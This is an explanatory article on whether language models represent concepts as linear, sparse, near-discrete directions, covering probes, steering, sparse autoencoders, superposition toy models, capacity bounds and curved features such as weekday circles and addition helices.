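# Do language models represent concepts as linear, sparse and near-discrete features?

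## How language models turn text into vectors

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Inside the network, the text is represented as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each stage of the computation uses only the vectors from earlier stages, so any information the network has extracted from the text, such as its language or topic, must be present in those vectors.

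The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that such properties correspond to fixed directions in the space of vectors. Researchers often add that only a few properties are active on any one input, and that each behaves almost like a symbol, either present or absent. Other researchers think many concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces instead. Most of this work is recent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

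### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a table, called the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token. The model looks up each token's row and uses it as the token's vector. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

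The layers bring in the context. Each layer has two parts. An attention block computes, for every token, a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves; this is how "river", three words earlier, can alter the vector for "bank". A feed-forward block then passes each token's vector separately through a non-linear function. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

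vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

This running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the whole architecture in these terms in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so researchers can inspect 32 successive vectors of that length for each token.

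To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's vector at the last position, the only position whose computation can draw on the entire text. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by a second table, the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, equal to the dot product of the rescaled vector and that token's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as p = softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the last layer's vector, LN the rescaling and W the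 unembedding matrix.

Ferrando and colleagues show that, if we ignore the rescaling, these additions let us split the score for any token into a contribution from the input embedding and one from each block.

The word "embedding" can mislead because it has two meanings. In older work it refers only to the input table. In the debate over linear representations, "embedding space" covers the activations at every layer, and Lee and colleagues write emb(x) for the hidden vector of an input x at any layer. The difference matters because a row of the input table depends on one token, while an activation in a middle layer can also reflect all the text before that token.

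### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a model's activations encode, such as "this text is in French". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for the geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to the property, and requires that structure to be causally relevant to what the model does. The first definition has the advantage of leaving open whether the property corresponds to a line, a curve or no simple structure at all.

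A direction is a fixed vector v in activation space. The dot product v·h measures how far along v an activation h lies. "French" has a direction v if activations on French text lie further along v than activations on other text, and if pushing an activation along v makes the model treat its input as more French. Researchers talk about directions rather than the 4,096 individual numbers because the residual stream has no special axes. Barez and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs.

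At the last step, directions exist by construction. The unembedding matrix contains a vector for each of the two words, u(queen) and u(king). Since each score is a dot product, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities equals h·(u(queen) − u(king)), so how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king" depends only on where h lies along one fixed direction. Lee and colleagues stress that this derivation covers only the layer just before the unembedding. Whether anything similar holds at layer 15 has to be tested empirically, and researchers have three main tools for doing so.

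The simplest method is the linear probe. A researcher collects activation vectors, labels each one with the property of interest, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label for an activation vector h. For a yes-or-no property, a sum above zero predicts yes, and for a quantity, the sum is the estimate. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but not that the model uses it.

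Steering can help show whether a model uses a feature when it produces text. During the computation, a researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the feature's vector, and observes the output. When α is positive, this always raises the measured amount of the feature, because v·(h + αv) = v·h + α‖v‖². The experiment tests whether the text changes to match. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

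Probes and many steering methods need a researcher who already has a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors and z lists how much of each to use. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the relative weight of the two terms. With a dictionary eight times as wide as the activation, a 4,096-number vector gets 32,768 candidate directions. That is more than the space has dimensions, so the directions must overlap a little. Some variants fix the number of active entries, usually at 32 to 150 according to Barez and colleagues.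 One of the early features found this way was for words beginning with "w", in the small open model Pythia-70M.

### King, man, woman, queen

The first widely noticed sign of linear structure came from the input table of a recurrent language model, an older kind of network. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained the model on 320 million words of broadcast news. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". Grammatical relations showed the same pattern, with the step from "apples" to "apple" roughly matching the step from "cars" to "car". Mikolov and his colleagues proposed that each relation has its own constant offset, and so its own direction.

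Researchers answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing woman − man + king and finding the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (Lee, 2015) shows that, if all vectors have length one, this is the word x that minimises ‖man − woman − king + x‖, which means it comes nearest to completing a parallelogram. On 8,000 grammar questions of this form, Mikolov and colleagues got 39.6% right with their largest vectors, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

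Scores rose quickly, and Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reached 75% on a test of 19,544 questions with word vectors built from counts of which words occur near one another. Lee and colleagues cite this result as a warning, because the accuracy of GloVe vectors fell below 30% on a larger test called BATS. The gap looks even wider in the original BATS experiment. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS.

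The difference comes from what the tests contain. More than half of the older test's questions about meaning cover one relation, between capitals and countries, while BATS spreads 99,200 questions evenly over 40 relations. The method still mostly worked on inflections such as strong:stronger. But of the ten relations that build one word from another, such as life:lifeless, only three reached 20% accuracy, and accuracy was also low on dictionary relations (synonyms, parts and wholes).

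Analogy tests are also usually scored under a rule that the answer cannot be one of the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) lifted this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases, such as "king" where the answer should be "queen". He also tested methods that do not follow the offset. For plurals, returning the starting word's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset was right 45% of the time. Much of the success on plurals therefore arises because words like "banana" and "bananas" are close together, whatever the direction between them.

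The offset still beat Linzen's baselines in every category, though by widely varying margins. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) replaced the nearest-word search with a measure of whether correctly matched pairs share an offset more than mismatched ones do. Real relations scored above chance and random ones at chance, but relations of meaning scored low. Newer vectors show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024), plain offsets with OpenAI's ADA-002 embeddings solved 76% of the inflection questions on BATS and 10% of the dictionary ones. On facts about the world, embeddings from Google's PaLM-Gecko scored 12% with the offset and 40% with a method that adds a trained classifier, so a relation can be recoverable from the vectors without being a constant offset. Analogies are therefore good evidence that some relations are approximately directions, but not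 that relations in general are.

### Linear, sparse and discrete are separate properties

People discussing the hypothesis often treat three questions as one: whether a feature corresponds to a direction, whether few features are active at once, and whether a feature takes two values or comes in degrees. The answers can vary independently, as some toy cases show.

Suppose a model processes weather reports, and a temperature of t degrees contributes t times a fixed vector v to the activation. Going from 10 to 20 degrees then moves the activation as far as going from 20 to 30, and a linear probe can recover t. This feature is linear, but it is graded rather than near-discrete, and it is not sparse because every report has a temperature. Latitude in Llama 2 is a real feature of roughly this type.

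Now suppose the activation contains a fixed vector when the text is French and lacks it otherwise. This feature is linear and two-valued, and in a mostly English collection it is usually off. Sparsity here refers to how few features are active. The activation itself need not contain zeros, since the sum of two dictionary vectors will normally have 4,096 non-zero entries. A sparse feature can also take more than two values. For example, a feature for praise might be zero on everything except reviews, where it varies with the strength of the praise. Several kinds of sparse autoencoder produce this pattern by setting a feature to zero below a threshold and leaving its value unchanged above it.

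A feature can be discrete without being linear. Take two bits, a and b, stored as the corners of a square, and let the feature be their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of them is 1. The feature is discrete because it has only two values. For a linear probe w₁a + w₂b + c to detect it, the sum must be positive at (1,0) and (0,1), which gives w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, and so w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. But the sum must be zero or less at (0,0) and (1,1), which gives c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, and so w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no linear probe can detect the feature from these two bits. If a later layer computes the exclusive-or and adds the answer along a third axis, the same property becomes linear there. Linearity therefore describes a property at a particular place in a particular network, not the concept itself.

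Something similar happened with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is.

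A feature can also be sparse without having a single direction. For example, a model might represent the month only when a text mentions a date, and place the twelve months around a circle so that December is next to January. A straight line in calendar order would put those two months at opposite ends.

A yes-or-no probe can hide the difference between two-valued and graded features, because its output has only two values in either case. For example, a probe that classifies the weather model's reports as warm or not warm would split them at some temperature, but only because of the probe's threshold. To tell the cases apart, one has to plot the values of w·h before applying the threshold and see whether they form two clumps or spread out along the line.

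## The view that activations are sparse sums of directions

The most influential account of what activations contain combines two of these properties, linearity and sparsity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation h as a weighted sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Each Wᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and xᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. Almost all xᵢ are zero for any given token. On a French sentence about a bridge, the sum would include the "French" and "bridge" directions and perhaps a few hundred others, but not the directions for DNA sequences or Python code.

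The step from strengths to activation has to be linear, but the strengths themselves can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text. For example, it may take many layers to work out whether a passage is sarcastic. The strengths can also come in degrees. The formula does require each feature to mean the same thing however strong the other features are. Elhage and colleagues call this decomposability and consider it the most important property, because it would let researchers study a network one feature at a time.

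### Why a network would use directions

The main argument for storing features as directions is that the next layer can use them easily. A neuron in a feed-forward block takes the dot product of the activation with its own weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a feature has a direction, a neuron whose weights point along it will respond to the feature in a single step. A feature like the exclusive-or of two stored bits needs an extra layer of computation before a neuron can respond to it. Models have a limited number of layers, so a layout that saves a step should be useful.

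Elhage and colleagues add two further reasons. A neuron computes a weighted sum, which grows as the input matches the weights more closely, so a layer's simplest operation already produces a linear feature. Representing features as directions may also help a model generalise. Suppose a later layer has weights that raise the probability of French words whenever an activation lies far along the "French" direction. Those weights will also work on French texts about topics absent from training.

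All three arguments are about efficiency. The paper calls it an intuition that non-linear representations are generally inefficient, and its appendix constructs one that works.

One difficulty is that a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

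The proposed answer is superposition, in which the network uses directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. In a high-dimensional space, the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The directions therefore interfere, and a feature that is present also registers slightly along the directions of absent features. This interference is small if few features are active at once, so in this account sparsity lets the network store so many directions.

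### The toy model of superposition

To find out whether training would actually produce this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built networks so small that they could inspect everything, and fed them artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

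h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only one feature, W = (1, 0), or store both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). In the second case, an input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The two dot products are 0.8 and −0.8, the ReLU turns the negative one into zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are active, they partly cancel. An input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and is reconstructed as (0.3, 0).

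The choice depends on how often such collisions happen. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the two features be equally important. If the network stores only one feature, the best it can output for the other is that feature's average value, which leaves an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, it cuts the error from 0.031 to 0.003. Storing the second feature removes an error roughly proportional to p and adds a collision error proportional to p², so sparser features favour superposition.

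Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with varying sparsity and relative importance. The solutions changed abruptly, from not representing the extra feature, to representing it in a shared dimension, to using the dimension for it alone.

The network represented more of the five features in its two dimensions as the data became sparser. On dense data, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

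The pentagon also shows that interference makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable, even when only one feature is active. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so if the vectors have length one, a fully active feature produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on each of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings. To reduce the positive ones, the trained networks used a slightly negative b and somewhat longer vectors. Removing them completely would take a squared length of about 1.45 and a b of about −0.45. A feature with a true value of 1 would then come back correctly, but a value of 0.5 would come back as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 would come back as 0.

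Superposition does not appear if the ReLU is missing. For a purely linear version of the network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, overlap never lowers the total loss, so the network keeps only the m most important features, however sparse the data is. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active, which is why the networks tend to arrange features in opposite pairs.

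In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed small regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and, over a wide range of sparsities, opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regularity was partly specific to the toy model. The arrangement of features that tend to occur together seems more relevant to language. These features had perpendicular directions if there was room and directions close together if there was not, while features that rarely coincide tended to have opposite directions. Superposition could support computation as well as storage. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 of its 100 input features.

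Interference also gives attackers something to exploit. They can make many tiny changes, each to a different feature, that add up to a large error in the feature that matters most. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled in the toy networks as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the experiment, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and reports that changing the amount of superposition changes how robust the network is, and vice versa.

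None of this tests whether features in a language model are linear or sparse. The researchers built both properties into the toy model by writing h = Wx into the network and generating sparse data. The experiments show that, if features have these properties, ordinary training can produce a network that represents more of them than there are dimensions.

### What sparse autoencoders found in real models

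Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. But if activations are sparse sums, a sparse autoencoder should recover the terms of the sum. It computes the strength of each feature in its dictionary as fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + cᵢ), the same operation a neuron performs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose this method over more powerful algorithms partly for that reason, since a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract.

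The researchers decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block of a one-layer transformer. The individual neurons were hard to interpret. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

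One of these features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers fixed features at high values, the model generated text that matched the features' interpretations. These effects are good evidence because the autoencoder was trained without access to the model's output. No single neuron is equivalent to the Arabic feature, and the neuron whose activity most closely matches it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

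Bricken and colleagues picked this example, and others for Hebrew and DNA sequences, because a program can easily check whether they are right. For a broader test, one of the authors rated how interpretable 162 features and neurons were in parts of their activity range, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. A score above 8 meant the activity was fairly easy to interpret. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis.

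The researchers also measured how much the model's predictions worsened when they replaced the block's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the block provides, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. As a control, they randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest, so they concluded that training had created structure beyond the statistics of the text.

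Bricken and colleagues note that a one-layer model is a favourable case for the linear view, because its neurons' outputs feed almost directly into the scores for the next token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through it.

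| Features in the dictionary | Share never active on 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which for the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. The features were much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. One responded both to security flaws in code and to general discussion of them. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, amplifying a feature often changed the model's output in the expected way.

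The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Some of that remainder could be rare features missing from the dictionaries, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries to get their own features. But the remainder could also contain structure that is not a sparse sum. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's own computations. The number of active features also needs cautious interpretation, because the autoencoder's sparsity penalty lowers it regardless of what the model does.

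### Recent evidence from other methods

Some newer support for linearity does not depend on autoencoders. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains of concepts such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia in four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They covered five domains, including places, people and organisms, and kept only facts the models already got right.

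Given a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", a model must get from its activation for "Osaka" to the answer "Japan". The researchers approximated this computation with a linear map, s → Ws + b, fitted separately for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running the map backwards from a parent such as Japan gave a direction for "part of Japan". To test these directions, they checked whether the activation of a child not used in fitting had its largest dot product with the direction of its true parent. They also edited activations, for example by subtracting "part of France" from "Paris" and adding "part of Germany", to see whether the model would then favour Germany. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

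The directions identified the right parent in 53% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and domain. The edits were much less reliable, succeeding in 12% to 75% of cases. They did worst on Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, where they worked for 55% of places but only 12% of organisms. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear. Maps fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but edits based on them mostly failed. This is a clear case where a probe can detect information that the model does not use in that form.

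These results are still good evidence that individual parents, such as "part of Asia", have approximate directions. The relation as a whole uses more dimensions, since both tests worked best when the researchers let the maps use 150 to 250 dimensions out of a few thousand.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked at the angles between directions. They built 32 axes from pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and soft–hard, and measured where 360 words fell along each one. The positions correlated with human survey ratings on every axis, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

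The axes overlapped heavily. The top three dimensions captured more than 45% of their total variance in a small Llama model and more than 33% in a large one, compared with about 9% for any three dimensions if the axes had been perpendicular. Because of this overlap, steering a word towards "beautiful" also tended to make the model rate it as softer. In general, the side effect on another axis was proportional to the cosine of the angle between that axis and the steered one.

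This fits the toy networks, which placed related features side by side when they had too few dimensions to keep all features separate. The overlaps here follow human associations, which counts against the view that interference is meaningless noise from packing. These axes are also not sparse, since almost every word falls somewhere between soft and hard.

### How many features can fit

The superposition argument works only if a very large number of directions can coexist without too much interference, and mathematicians can work out how many are possible. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) first splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one.

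Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of directions, f(z) = Az, where z lists the strengths of m features and the columns a₁, …, aₘ of A are their representation vectors. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation recovers its strength to within some error ε:

|bᵢ·f(z) − zᵢ| < ε

Steering relies on linear representation, while linear probes rely on linear accessibility. A feature's representation vector and its probe vector can differ. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A probe along (1, 0) responds to both "cat" and "happy". The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it recovers "cat" perfectly. Each probe needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues show that the representation vectors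 of different features can even point in nearly the same direction, but not if all the vectors have lengths close to one.

They then ask how many dimensions d a layer needs if at most k of the m features are active at once. If any method of decoding is allowed, classical results in compressed sensing give an answer on the order of

k log(m/k)

The decoder looks through every set of strengths that could have produced the activation and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. That requires solving an optimisation problem, which is far more than a neuron can do in one step. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions on the order of

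k² log m

is enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. In every case the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The real difference is in how many can be active together, since the dimensions needed grow in proportion to k with general decoding and almost as k² with linear probes.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough assigns each feature a random vector, with entries of +1/√d or −1/√d chosen by coin flips, and uses the same vector as the feature's probe. If no two vectors overlap by more than μ, then k active features of strength at most 1 can change a reading by at most kμ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the error within ε. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Summed over all pairs, this bound shows that about 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions are enough, and substituting μ = ε/k gives 4k²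 ln(m)/ε². The k is squared because halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions.

To show that linear probes cannot do much better, Garg and colleagues consider the table of all the dot products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because the vectors have only d entries. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem about graphs then implies that some probe picks up this much interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when exactly those k are active. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe changes the result by at most a constant factor.

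For example, among one million random directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, a typical pair overlaps by about 1/√d, or 0.016. Some of the roughly 500 billion pairs will overlap by much more, but the bound above gives at least an 84% chance that none exceeds 0.12. Suppose that none does, that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that a probe reports a feature as present when its reading is above one half. Four active features can then disturb a reading by at most 0.48, so the probe reads every combination of four correctly. With five, the limit rises to 0.60, which no longer rules out errors.

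Most combinations cause much less disturbance than the worst one. The overlaps have random signs and largely cancel, so the typical disturbance grows only as √(k/d).

| Active features (k) | Limit on interference (0.12 × k) | Typical interference √(k/d) | Absent features wrongly reported, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.07 | almost none |
| 100 | 12 | 0.16 | about 700 |
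| 300 | 36 | 0.27 | about 32,000 |

The last column treats the interference as normally distributed. With 20 active features, simple probes almost never make a mistake. With 100, each probe is still right more than 99.9% of the time, but there are a million probes, so hundreds of them give false alarms. To rule out every error at k = 100, the random construction would need about 2.2 million dimensions, more than it would take to give each feature its own dimension. If a model has hundreds of active features per token, as the autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet might suggest, it cannot rely on the worst-case guarantee. It would have to tolerate some errors or have directions that are better arranged than random ones. The arrangement matters because the features active in a real text are related, so their overlaps may not cancel as random ones do.

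The theorem removes an objection to the sparse-sum view by showing that 4,096 dimensions are enough for a million linear features. It does not show that any model uses its dimensions this way. Garg and colleagues assume that activations are sums of directions, use random vectors to prove that the space suffices, and make no claim about what training produces. They also leave open how well linear probes could work if the representation were not linear, so the result is not evidence that features are directions rather than curves. Nor could the next layer read a million features individually. If it has 16,000 neurons, it takes only 16,000 dot products with the activation, so most of the features could affect it only in combination with others.

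## The view that many concepts lie on curved surfaces

A single number, the feature's strength, is enough to represent whether a text is in French. It is not enough for the months, because an activation has to represent both whether the text mentions a month and which month it is. A model could give each month its own direction, but twelve unrelated directions would not represent that June is next to July and half a year from December.

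Many researchers think that models instead place the values of such a concept along a curve or a curved surface, which they call a manifold. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, express this as a small change to the formula for a sparse sum:

h = ρ₁v₁(x) + ρ₂v₂(x) + …

The strengths ρᵢ are mostly zero, as before. The unit vector vᵢ(x) stays within the feature's own small subspace, but its direction can change with the input x. The month feature could point one way on text about June and a slightly different way on text about July. If every vᵢ is constant, the formula is the usual sum of directions.

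### Why a circle is not two directions

A circle lies in a plane, and two directions span a plane. So why not call the horizontal coordinate one feature and the vertical coordinate another, and keep the sum of directions as it was? Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, answer with a definition. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes to get coordinates a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

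- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture of cases that do not overlap, and in one group of cases b is fixed at zero, so only a varies.

Latitude and longitude are an example of independence, since a place's latitude gives little information about its longitude. Dog breeds could be a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and text about a poodle moves the activation only along the poodle direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into independent parts or make it a mixture.

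If the points (cos θ, sin θ) are generated with every angle θ equally likely, their two coordinates are uncorrelated, because the average of cos θ · sin θ is zero. But the coordinates are not independent. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal one is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes does not make them independent, because the circle is unchanged by rotation. The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so there is no sizeable group of cases in which one coordinate stays fixed. Listing the coordinates as two separate features would leave out the most important fact about them, which is that they depend on each other.

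Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the mutual information between the two coordinates, measured at the rotation that makes it smallest. It is zero for independent coordinates. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, which is high for mixtures. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 48%. The second score would be lower if the points covered the whole circle instead of clumping by day.

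### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features without choosing the concepts in advance. They began with sparse autoencoders trained on two open models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In each, the values lay around a circle in the right order. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, and they were unsure whether their method had missed other curved features or whether few existed.

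A circle in a plot of a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave the models calendar problems, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

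Random guessing would solve about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic.

In the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a linear probe that turned the activation for the starting day into a point on a circle. They moved the point, for example from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so the position on the circle was the only information about the day left in that activation. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

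Editing the plane found by clustering worked nearly as well as editing one fitted to these prompts. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's score 2.0 points above the old one's, compared with 2.6 points for the fitted circle. The researchers also moved the point to places where no day normally lies, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius, and Mistral's answer corresponded to the point's angle. In a separate test, phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay on the Tuesday side of Monday. The circle therefore seems to represent a continuous position in the week, not just seven labels.

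These experiments show that the position on the circle determines which day the model starts from, but not how the model gets from Monday to Wednesday. It could rotate the point by two sevenths of a circle, or convert the day to some other form and do the calculation in that form.

### A helix for addition

Ordinary addition gives a more detailed picture of a calculation on curves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. They looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and found strong ones that recurred every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The activations for 0 to 99 also had a roughly straight component that rose with the number. The researchers combined these patterns in one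 formula:

h ≈ C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list B(a) contains nine values, and C is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each pair of cosine and sine describes a circle, and the linear term a stretches the circles into a helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 27 and 37 share a point because both end in 7. They differ in their position on the period-100 circle and in the value of the linear term.

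Numbers on circles can be added by turning, as on a clock. To add 27 and 5 on the period-10 circle, start at 7/10 of a full turn and go 5/10 further. This gives 12/10 of a turn, the same position as 2/10, and 2 is the last digit of 32. On the period-100 circle, 27/100 plus 5/100 gives 32/100. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into scores for the possible answers.

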